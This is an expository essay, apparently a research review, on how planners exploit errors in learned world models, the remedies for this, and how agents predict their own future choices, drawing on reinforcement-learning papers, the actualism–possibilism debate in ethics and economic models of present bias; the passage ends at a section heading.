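To separate large inversions from trivial ones, the paper calls a model ε-exploitable if the environment favours one policy by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. Suppose the real values of two policies are 5 and 3 and the model predicts 3 and 5. The two forecast errors add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. In general, an inversion larger than ε requires a forecast error larger than ε. The simulation lemma limits forecast errors, so it also limits inversions. Setting its bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

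H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is again the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in a one-step prediction. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the model has no inversion larger than ε.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces up to 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01) has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one that misplaces up to 0.01% (δ = 0.0001) has one of 101. Looking about ten times as far ahead therefore takes a model a hundred times as accurate. The tolerated inversion of 1 is also a smaller share of the largest possible value at the longer horizon, 1% over 101 steps compared with 9% over 11.

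The formula gives the longest horizon that is safe for every model with a given δ, so a particular model may be safe for much longer. It is least useful for models of deterministic worlds, where even a millimetre's error makes δ equal to 1. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then only two steps. Experiments are needed to show whether planners exploit such models in practice.

### Robots that relied on imaginary grasps

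Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner called RP1 to improve its own plans. RP1 starts with a plan, then repeatedly runs it through a learned world model, checks how close the predicted result is to the goal, and adjusts the plan. The world model stays fixed while RP1 learns, so RP1 learns to make plans that look good in that model. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target, using only camera images.

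RP1 beat the other planners on this task with 9 roll-outs per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest of them. But when Sommer and Schilling examined its failures, they found that one world-model often predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. More search could not have helped, because the missed grasp looked like success in the simulation. So they ran RP1 on the task, retrained the world-model on what happened, including the failures, and then retrained the planner.

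Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these trials because of how the benchmark sets its goals. The researchers therefore also report a "hard" score, which is 0 for doing nothing and 100 for succeeding every time.

| World-model | Success rate before | Success rate after | Hard score before | Hard score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

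The false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, where the researchers had found them. Some of the improvement may come simply from more training data, but the drop in false grasps suggests that the new data corrected the error the planner had been exploiting.

Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, used a world-model more sparingly. They left an existing robot policy in charge and let a planner take over briefly when a monitor detected that the robot had stopped making progress. They ran 3,000 pairs of trials on ten kitchen tasks, using the same starting position and random seed within each pair, so any difference in the result came from the planner. Success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. In 369 pairs the robot succeeded only with the planner, and in 102 it succeeded only without it. Overall success fell on just one task, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet. The model predicted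 grasps on the thin bottle that did not happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over.

### Language-model agents with a simulator

Language-model agents can also consult a world-model before they act. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave this option to nine models that process both text and images. The agents had to cross a grid without falling, find their way through a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. They could try an action in a simulator before taking it. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

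| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

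Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator than without it. When the researchers told the agents to simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell further. Agents that used the simulator more also succeeded less often, although they may have used it more because their tasks were harder.

The simulator had no errors to exploit, so model exploitation can't explain these losses. The agents often looped, replanned without making progress, or misread the results. Many used the simulator to confirm one guess when they could have compared several. The researchers also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Only the two Llama models used it in more than 10% of cases, and accuracy hardly changed for any model. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so later agents may make better use of a simulator.

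*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose world model improves as they act. A language model predicts the result of each action. The system saves the actual result and, when the prediction is wrong, writes a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. With Gemma-4-26B, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in a text game about household chores and from 0.4% to 51.6% in one about science experiments.

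Task success rose much less. With the same model and a standard prompting method, it went from 23.9% to 26.1% in the household game and from 44.4% to 52.2% in the science game. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the changes in four comparisons ranged from −3.0 to +3.3 points, all within the margin of error.

In a further test, the researchers cleared the saved experience before each run, and exact predictions in the science game fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. But clearing it before each task lowered task success by only about one point, partly because the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its experience between them. Zhang and colleagues also note that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct once it sees the result.

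Prediction quality still matters when the agent acts on the predictions. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues gave the same agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect ones. The agent chose the right action less often with noisy predictions than with none, and most often with perfect ones.

### Penalties for uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to rank plans by their predicted value minus a penalty for uncertainty. In the earlier example, with ten uncertain options worth 0 and a familiar one worth 1, a planner that subtracts one standard deviation from each uncertain estimate will choose an uncertain option only if its original estimate is above 2. This reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 82% to 21%.

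The penalty also makes the planner reject some good plans. Suppose there is only one uncertain option, and it is really worth 1.8. Without the penalty, the planner would choose it over the familiar option 79% of the time. With the penalty, it would do so only 42% of the time. A larger penalty protects the planner better against overrated options but makes it reject more plans that would have worked.

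Some methods are more cautious still. Robust planning ranks each policy by its lowest value across all models within some range of the learned one. MOReL changes the learned model so that uncertain transitions lead to a bad state the agent can never leave. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that MOReL has strong guarantees about how far its policy can fall short of the best one. But if the worst case includes very unlikely models, almost any new plan can look dangerous.

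A planner can also stay close to behaviour in the model's training data. In Crosby and colleagues' robot, the planner searched only near the action that the existing policy proposed, and varied it in ways that were common in the recorded data. With more generic variations, success on four of the tasks fell from 80.9% to 76.2%. Such a limit does not prevent every error. RP1 already kept its actions within a range set by its training data, but a missed grasp can consist of ordinary movements. Qu and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that a planner that considers only what the data cover can hardly do better than the behaviour in the data.

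For language-model agents, Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that hides a prediction when the model gave its words low probability. With GPT-5.4-mini and the standard prompting method, the agent succeeded in 49.3% of household tasks without a world-model, 43.3% with unfiltered predictions and 50.8% with filtered ones. The filter mainly removed the harm done by the predictions. It can't catch a false prediction that the model makes with confidence.

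### Ensembles

A penalty requires some measure of uncertainty, and a common way to get one is to train several models on the task from different random starting points. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so the planner can treat disagreement as a warning. It can also average their predictions to reduce the error. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the highest of ten estimates is too high by 0.69 on average instead of 1.54.

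But models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all five models, averaging their predictions reduces the overestimate only to 1.19. And if all five predict that a missed grasp will hold the cube, there is no disagreement to warn the planner.

Crosby and colleagues used five networks to estimate how close the robot was to finishing its task. Replacing them with a single network lowered success on four tasks from 82.3% to 74.0%. The networks' estimates both triggered the planner and scored its plans, so the drop doesn't show how much of the benefit came from less exploitation. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and for every prediction. That was manageable here because the networks were small and ran in parallel, but five copies of a large video model would need much more compute.

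### Shorter roll-outs

Planning over a shorter horizon gives errors less time to grow, as the safe-horizon formula makes precise. Crosby and colleagues' planner imagined ten steps, carried out five, and then returned control to the original policy. The planner only had to bring the robot to a point from which that policy could finish the task.

The drawback is that the planner misses whatever happens after the roll-out ends. Many planners therefore add an estimate of the value of the last imagined situation. Qu and colleagues' driving planner does this because it looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, and the consequences of entering a junction often come later. If the estimate is too high for some situations, the planner will steer towards them, so adding it replaces one source of exploitable error with another.

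### Data from the planner's own behaviour

Collecting data in the states the planner visits can correct the model's errors, which penalties, ensembles and short roll-outs leave in place. This is efficient because the errors that cause losses are those about the plans the planner chooses.

Such data include failures. A robot arm can miss a cube many times without much harm, but a car can't learn about crashes on public roads. Recordings of good drivers rarely show what follows from a mistake, so Qu and colleagues staged mistakes in a simulator. They let partly trained drivers make errors, added scripted ones such as braking too late, and recorded the consequences. At every step, an expert program supplied the action the driver should have taken. The model then continued to learn from the planner's own driving, also in simulation.

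More data of the same kind can also repeat a misleading pattern. In driving records, hard braking often comes just before a collision, so a model can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. A planner that relied on this model would avoid braking when braking was most needed. Qu and colleagues added a training rule that penalizes the model whenever it predicts more risk for a manoeuvre with extra braking than for the same manoeuvre without it. They could write this rule because they already knew that extra braking should not increase the risk.

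Each round of retraining also changes which plans look best, so the planner may start to exploit errors that the new data don't cover. Sommer and Schilling report that retraining reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it, and that nobody can yet predict when it will return.

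## How a planner fills in its own future choices

Better data can correct a planner's world-model, but every plan longer than one step also needs an assumption about what the planner will do later. The planner can assume that it will always choose well, predict what it will actually choose, or combine the two.

### Three planning rules

Under every rule, the planner scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one. It uses its world-model to predict the next observation o and reward r. The rules differ only in how they value the situation that follows.

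A plan-following planner assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. Its score for action a after history h is

Q\*(h, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q\*(hao, a′) ]

The average is over the observations that the world-model predicts, hao is the history with one more turn added, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Because Q\* appears on both sides of the equation, the full calculation takes a maximum at every later step instead of using a prediction of what the planner will do. AIXI plans this way.

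A self-predicting planner maximizes once, over its present action, and takes the rest from its self-model:

Q¹(h, a) = average of [ r + γ · V̂(hao) ]

Here V̂ is the total reward the planner expects if its self-model supplies every later action and its world-model supplies every later observation. The planner still counts rewards over its full horizon, so it is no more short-sighted than AIXI.

A k-step planner maximizes over its next k actions and predicts the ones after that. Meulemans and colleagues define its score by repeating one line k − 1 times, starting from Q¹:

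Qᵏ(h, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Qᵏ⁻¹(hao, a′) ]

The swimmer has only two choices, to jump and then to swim. A plan-following swimmer values jumping at q̂, its estimate of the chance that the sea lets it across. A self-predicting swimmer values jumping at p̂ × q̂, where p̂ is its predicted chance of choosing to swim. A two-step planner agrees with the plan-follower because it has no choices left to predict. The three values all differ if the crossing is longer and the swimmer must also decide, halfway across, whether to carry on or sink. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of choosing well when it enters the water and another 70% chance at the halfway point. Let q̂ be 0.9, and let staying still be worth 0.5.

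| Rule | Choice on entering the water | Choice at halfway | Predicted value of jumping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-predicting (k = 1) | predicted | predicted | 0.44 | stays |
| Two-step (k = 2) | assumed best | predicted | 0.63 | jumps |
| Plan-following | assumed best | assumed best | 0.90 | jumps |

If the self-model is right, jumping is worth 0.44 and only the self-predicting swimmer decides correctly. If the swimmer would always carry on, jumping is worth 0.9 and the self-predicting swimmer loses 0.4 by staying. Maximizing over more steps therefore has the same effect as trusting one's later self more. A k-step planner multiplies the self-model's estimate of the distant future by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 that estimate keeps 35% of its weight after 10 steps and 1% after 44.

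A swimmer that applied any of these rules in the water would swim, because only swimming gives it a chance of arriving. A forecast of 70% is therefore too low for a swimmer that always follows its rule. If p is really below 1, something other than the rule, such as panic or a change to the swimmer's program, must sometimes decide the action.

Predicting its own behaviour also saves an agent computation. Hübner, Burattini and colleagues built agents that do this, each running on a library of plans that a developer wrote in advance (*Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, 2025). On a grid with eight possible moves per square, a search of every 10-move plan covers about a billion sequences. An agent that knows its own program and can predict its world exactly has only one future to work out. In one test, the agent's plans moved it to whichever neighbouring square was closest to its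 destination, which made it move back and forth forever behind a wall. By simulating itself, the agent could foresee that it would return to a square it had already visited. It then searched for other moves until it found a square from which its usual plans would take it to the destination, so the number of steps it chose by search was not fixed in advance.

### A self-model that learns from its own planner

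Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed Self-AIXI, a counterpart to AIXI that learns its self-model by watching its own actions. It starts with a list of policies it might be following and gives each one a weight. It predicts its next action by taking the weighted average of the policies' predictions, written ζ. After each action, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then divides by the probability ζ gave to it.

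Suppose the swimmer thinks it is equally likely to be one that always swims or one that swims half the time, so its estimate of the chance that it will swim, p̂, is 0.75. If it jumps and swims, the probability it gives to "always" rises to 0.5 × 1/0.75, or 67%, and p̂ rises to 0.83. If it jumps and swims a second time, p̂ rises to 0.9.

Self-AIXI chooses its present action by the rule Q¹, with ζ as its self-model. The best of several scores is never below their average, so the agent estimates that its chosen action is at least as good as the behavior it had predicted for itself. That action joins the history, ζ learns to predict the improved behavior, and the agent then improves on that prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, although it never maximizes over more than one step. Meulemans and colleagues describe the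 same process for k-step planners. Once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, maximizing over another k steps amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on. The game-playing program MuZero similarly trains its policy to predict the results of its own search.

One of the conditions is quite strict. On average, the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance after its most damaging action must be less than 1/γ times its shortfall after its usual action. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be up to about 11% larger than the second, but with γ = 0.99 it can be only about 1% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition outside some exotic cases, but they do not prove it. They also compared simplified versions of the two agents in five environments, and the self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in two.

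The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be on its list. Adding it is hard because a longer list changes ζ, and the new ζ changes which actions score highest, so the agent's policy is no longer the one just added. Catt and colleagues left this problem open. Meulemans and colleagues solved it, as did Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

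Both solutions can use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a program can ask about the behaviour of any program, including itself. For example, it can ask whether it will swim with a probability above 50%. The difficult case is a swimmer that consults this forecast and does the opposite. If the true probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. It then answers "yes" half the time, so the swimmer swims half the time and a forecast of 50% is correct. Wyeth and colleagues prove that an ordinary computer can approximate such an oracle as closely as one likes, though it cannot calculate how close the approximation is.

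Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's combined prediction, ρ, then divides into two factors at each turn:

ρ(a, o | h) = ρ(a | h) · ρ(o | h, a)

The factor ρ(a | h) is the self-model and ρ(o | h, a) is the world-model. An agent that predicts with ρ can still use any of the planning rules. If it chooses actions using only the world-model and maximizes at every step, it is a plan-following planner. Unlike Self-AIXI, this agent also revises its beliefs about the world when it sees what it has done, which matters if the world contains agents like itself.

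### Professor Procrastinate

These results show what each rule does, but not which rule an agent should follow when it expects to choose badly later. Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly through one example. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, introduced it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in their 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism".

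The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives one version of the Professor Procrastinate case. A graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present at a job interview. If he accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If he accepts but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would freely choose not to.

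Possibilists hold that he should accept. Their argument runs:

1. A person ought to carry out the best course of action open to them over their whole life.
2. The best course open to Procrastinate is to accept and write the review.
3. Anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.
4. So Procrastinate ought to accept.

Actualists hold that he should decline:

1. A person ought to take the available action that would have the best results, given everything that would in fact follow, including their own later choices.
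2. If Procrastinate accepted, he would not write the review, and the student would get no job.
3. If he declined, the student would get a second-rate job.
4. So Procrastinate ought to decline.

Possibilists thus value an action by the best continuation, as a plan-following planner does, while actualists value it by what the agent would actually do next, as a self-predicting planner with an accurate self-model does. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, a possibilist values accepting at 1 and an actualist values it at 0.

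The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend disasters. It would require Procrastinate to accept even if his failure to write would lead to the student's death. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that he will not write. This keeps the theory consistent. But a planner has to output one action, and if it acts on the conditional duty, it does what actualists recommend.

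Another objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well would tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell the child to turn left. Feldman's example shows that good advice can differ from what a person ought to do, but Procrastinate has to choose for himself, and he cannot deliberately use a false belief the way we use false advice with the child.

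Possibilism also has trouble choosing between first steps that leave the same best outcome possible. Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity. He could donate his spare money tomorrow after either evening, but he would do so only if he had read Singer. Possibilism permits the games because they are part of one of the best courses he could follow. A plan-following planner would likewise score the two evenings equally and might pick either.

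The main objection to actualism is that it excuses bad behaviour. Procrastinate escapes a duty merely because he is lazy. In a harsher case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today. He could refrain on both days, yet actualism implies that he should kill today. Actualists can reply that ignoring what he would do tomorrow leads to nine more deaths. But the objection is that he is using his own future crime to justify a present one.

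Jackson and Pargetter accept a surprising consequence of actualism, that Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have had no duty to decline. The first verdict is about a single act, and the second is about a whole course of action. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) accordingly separates the evaluation of options from the choice of which options to compare. Jackson and Pargetter also have to reject the possibilist's third premise, because on their view Procrastinate ought to accept and write but ought not to accept.

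The Stanford version assumes that Procrastinate would certainly fail. Jackson later proposed, as the philosopher Stephen White explains in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, that an agent should weigh its possible later choices by their probabilities. This is the rule Q¹. Let b be the value of following the best course to the end, s the value of the safe alternative, f the value of starting and failing, and w the probability of following through. Starting is better when w·b + (1 − w)·f is above s, or

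w > (s − f) / (b − f)

Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 1, declining is worth 0.5, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0. Procrastinate should then accept if he is more than 50% likely to write it. If accepting but not writing it is a disaster worth −9, he should accept only if he is more than 95% likely to write it. At the other extreme, White describes Green, who has committed a serious crime and stands outside a police station, fairly sure that if he goes in to confess he will walk straight out. If confessing is worth 1, staying outside 0 and a failed attempt −0.01, he should go in even with a 1% chance of confessing. A planner that predicts its own choices will therefore sometimes try even when it expects to fail.

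For most planning purposes this looks like the better rule, provided the probabilities are right. Possibilism has a stronger case as an account of blame. In a chapter on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, Timmerman combines the two by using possibilism as the standard for which actions are right and actualism as the method for deciding what to do. *Moral Obligations* also defends views with two moral "oughts". *Probabilism* offers a solution for people whose future choices are still open, so that there may be no fact about what they would do.

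### What a present decision can settle

Some philosophers reject both positions because neither accounts for how much the agent controls at the moment of decision. Goldman distinguished two senses in which Procrastinate can write the review. Procrastinate can take each step when its time comes, but he may still be unable to ensure now that the review gets written, because he will not write next week whatever he resolves today. Goldman came to think that the relevant sense is the one that requires present control, since a person cannot make practical use of advice that no present decision could carry out.

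Douglas Portmore developed this idea into securitism, the view that an agent should choose the best course that its present intentions and attitudes can secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second version of the example, in which Procrastinate would accept only to deceive the student. If he sincerely decided now to accept and write the review, however, he would do both. Under simple actualism he should still decline, because if he accepted, he would not write the review. Securitism implies that he should accept, since a decision he can make today would get the review written. If no decision today would have that effect, he should decline under securitism too.

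A self-predicting planner can follow securitism if its list of present actions includes forming intentions. Suppose the original swimmer will swim 80% of the time if it jumps with a firm resolve and 20% of the time if it jumps without one. With q̂ = 0.9, jumping with resolve is worth 0.72 and jumping without it is worth 0.18. If the planner lists only "jump", and its self-model expects each kind of jump half the time, it values jumping at 0.45 and stays on the island, which is worth 0.5. Its average prediction is correct, but it has predicted whether it would jump with resolve when it could have decided to.

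Portmore requires the attitudes to be reasonable. If someone could ensure that he eats a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it, securitism does not oblige him to form that belief. Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose character is bad enough to defeat every present intention. This is the old objection to actualism, but it now applies only to choices the agent can't settle in advance.

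Predictions cause worse errors when they concern choices that the agent is making at the same moment. Goldman imagines a driver, Jones, behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Her best option is to stay in her lane at her present speed, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. If she takes the lane change as given, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. If she takes her speed as given, she should stay in her lane. If she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck. Jones avoids this by comparing complete combinations of speed and lane. The formulas for all three planning rules also compare complete combinations if the action a describes everything the agent does at that moment.

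### Predicting the choice one is making

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent cannot sensibly assign probabilities to its present options. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. White illustrates part of the argument with someone deciding whether to get out of bed who thinks they will probably stay. That probability gives them no reason to stay, and if they took it as a reason to get up, they would undermine the forecast they were relying on. A person free to choose between two options can overturn any forecast of which one they will take.

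Rabinowicz examines a second argument, based on betting, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Many theorists measure how probable a person thinks something is by the odds at which they will bet on it. Suppose getting up is worth £4 more to you than staying in bed. Someone offers you a £3 ticket that pays £10 if you stay. You should buy it and stay in bed, since the £7 profit outweighs the £4. Now suppose they offer you a 30p ticket that pays £1 instead. The odds are the same, but a 70p profit doesn't outweigh the £4, so you should refuse and get up. Your answers depend on the size of the prize, so they don't measure how likely you thought you were to stay.

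This shows that bets are a poor way to measure the probabilities an agent gives its own choices. It rules out such probabilities only if a probability is nothing more than a disposition to bet. Rabinowicz suggests that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. He distinguishes a weak claim, that deliberators give none of their options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, from the strong claim that they give them no probabilities at all. In a reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi rejects even this statement of the weak claim as false and continues to argue that deliberation crowds out prediction.

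Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, answers arguments from agency, betting and decision theory against assigning probabilities to one's own options while deliberating, and proposes several uses for these probabilities. He also warns that banning them would damage much of the theory of rational belief. Vavova, in a comment on his paper, describes the original worry as whether it is rational to consider evidence of one's likely choice while deliberating. An agent could accept that it should not consider this evidence and still have a probability for each option, without treating that probability as a reason to choose.

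The planning formulas separate these issues. In Q¹, the probability that the self-model gives to the present action never affects that action's score, so Spohn and Levi are right that the planner doesn't need it in order to choose. It does need it in order to learn. Self-AIXI updates its self-model by dividing by the probability it had given to the action it took. Meulemans and colleagues' agent needs it for its world-model too, since

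ρ(o | h, a) = ρ(a, o | h) / ρ(a | h)

and the right-hand side is undefined when ρ(a | h) is 0. If the agent were certain that it would not jump, it would have no prediction of what would happen if it did. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require it to give every possible history some positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. It is enough to include, among the agent's hypotheses, one universe in which everything happens at random. Hájek makes a similar point about people, because the standard definition of conditional probability uses the same division. A defender of Levi can reply that the agent could calculate these probabilities after it has decided. That works for updating a self-model, but not for comparing the consequences of actions it has yet to choose between.

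The dispute hardly affects predictions of later choices, which are the only predictions a self-predicting planner relies on. White points out that Spohn and Levi's argument doesn't rule out predicting how a telephone call will go while deciding whether to make it, and Levi accepts this.

### When a prediction becomes an excuse

Some philosophers also object to predicting one's later choices. Berislav Marušić argues that if it is up to us whether we do something, we should settle the question by deciding, based on reasons, and that settling it by looking at evidence about ourselves evades the decision.

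White replies with the example of someone who wants to call their mother on Mother's Day but usually ends up saying something cruel. In predicting that they will be cruel, this person admits that deciding now will not settle how they speak later. They can still accept that they will choose the cruel words freely and be to blame for them. White concludes that they may send an email instead.

But White thinks some predictions of this kind are evasions. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and thinks he will reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will get a laugh. Suppose that lasting loyalty is worth 10, telling now 1, and telling later without the laugh 0. If Pierre has a 5% chance of staying loyal, keeping quiet is worth 0.5 on average, so under the rule Q¹ he should betray his friend today.

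White solves this by limiting which reasons can support a second-best option. Avoiding hurt to one's mother is a reason to send an email and also a reason to prefer a kind call to a cruel one, so it supports the same aim as the ideal course of action. Pierre's laugh is a reason against the ideal course, and loyalty has already outweighed it. White argues that it can't count again just because Pierre expects to be disloyal. Without the laugh, telling now is worth 0, and Pierre should keep quiet however small his chance of staying loyal. He could still tell the secret early for a reason that doesn't compete with loyalty, for example if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm.

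An ordinary reward-maximizing planner can't apply this test, because it combines all its reasons into one number. White notes that the test would rule nothing out if every reason came from a single value. A designer who wanted a planner to apply the test would have to record separately what each reward was for, and which rewards the ideal plan gives up.

White is less certain about Patty, who is trying to give up smoking. She keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again, and a new one would cost $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so keeping the packet passes White's test. But throwing it away would make her more likely to succeed. Expected value may be enough to explain her mistake. If she has an 80% chance of starting again, throwing the packet away costs her about $8 on average. If it also raises her chance of success by one percentage point,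 she should do it as long as she values giving up at more than $800. White is inclined to think something is also wrong with her attitude, and that a person with a difficult aim should first look for the plan most likely to succeed and only then try to limit the losses from failure.

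## Overrating one's future self

Patty keeps her cigarettes because she expects to start smoking again. Many people make the opposite mistake and overrate their future willpower. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking or resist tempting food still predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow. Such a person may be right about everything except what they will choose. In the swimmer's terms, q̂ is then right but p̂ is too high, so the whole gap between predicted and realized value comes from the error in the self-model.

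### Why people abandon their own plans

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that someone who plans how to spend a fixed sum over several years generally won't keep to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose you must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect that nearly everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off. They explain this with a model in which the agent gives full weight to what it experiences now and multiplies everything later by a number β. If β is below 1, the agent has a present bias. With β = 1/2, the two jobs count as 3.5 and 4 hours in February, so the agent prefers the earlier one. On 1 April they count as 7 and 4, so it prefers to wait, even though it has learned nothing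 new about the work.

Strotz proved that only one form of discounting avoids such reversals. The weight on a future date must shrink by the same factor k for each extra day of delay, so a delay of t days has weight kᵗ. The weights of two dates s days apart then always have the ratio kˢ, however soon the dates are. The discount factor γ works this way. Under present bias, weeks 2 and 3 count equally in week 1, but when week 2 arrives, it counts 1/β times as much as week 3.

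People who never notice this conflict keep making plans and dropping them, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts. Those who notice it can precommit, which means restricting their later options. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this cost him interest. He thought people would precommit more often if they knew what they would later want and be able to do. Where precommitment is impossible, a person can look for the best plan among those they will follow.

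O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two agents with the same present bias. A naive agent believes it will later want what it wants now, so it is a plan-following planner. A sophisticated agent correctly foresees its later choices, so it is a self-predicting planner with a perfect self-model.

### A report to write in four weeks

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's first example, someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday has to skip one of the next four films to write a report. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is always the same, so it doesn't affect the timing. An agent without present bias writes the report in week 1 and skips the film worth 3.

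A naive agent with β = 1/2 compares the full cost of writing now with half the cost of writing later.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Plan if it waits | Half the cost of that plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | write in week 2 | 2.5 | waits |
| 2 | 5 | write in week 3 | 4 | waits |
| 3 | 8 | write in week 4 | 6.5 | waits |
| 4 | 13 | none | none | writes |

The agent always knows how good the films will be, but the forecasts it makes of its own behaviour in weeks 1 and 2 are wrong. Its week 3 forecast is right only because the deadline leaves it no choice. It gives up 13 to write the report, when it could have given up only 3.

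A sophisticated agent works backwards from week 4, when it must write the report if it hasn't already. In week 3 it would wait, because writing then counts as 8 and writing in week 4 counts as only 6.5. In week 2, waiting therefore means writing in week 4, so it compares 5 with 6.5 and writes the report. In week 1, waiting means writing in week 2, which counts as 2.5 rather than 3, so it waits one week. The two agents first act differently in week 2, when the naive one waits because it expects to write in week 3, which counts as 4.

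Many people know that they procrastinate but underestimate how much. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes naive and sophisticated agents by the bias they believe they will have later. Let β̂ be that belief, with the true β still 1/2. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 is too optimistic but still writes the report in week 2, because it predicts that it would put off the work in week 3. An agent with β̂ = 0.65 expects to write in week 3 but writes in week 4, like the fully naive agent. An agent with β̂ = 0.62 does best. It wrongly believes that if it waited in week 1 it would write in week 3, and it prefers to write the report at once.

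*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) extends the model to more complicated tasks by representing a task as a network of steps, each with a cost, through which the agent finds a route from start to finish. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* proves that in any such network, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible cost, or twice the lowest when β = 1/2. In the cinema example, the lowest possible cost is 3. The sophisticated agent's cost is 5, and the naive agent's is more than four times the lowest.

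A naive agent can lose a great deal even with a slight bias. Suppose β = 0.9 and a task takes 1 hour in week 1 and 10% longer each week after that, with a deadline in week 25. Each week, doing the task next week seems to the naive agent like 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much work as doing it now. So it waits until the deadline, when the task takes 9.8 hours. A sophisticated agent does it in week 1, because it foresees that one delay would lead to another and that a two-week delay counts as 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 times the work. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when the effort comes immediately and the reward later, the sophisticated agent's largest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, but the naive agent's does not shrink.

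### Projects begun and not finished

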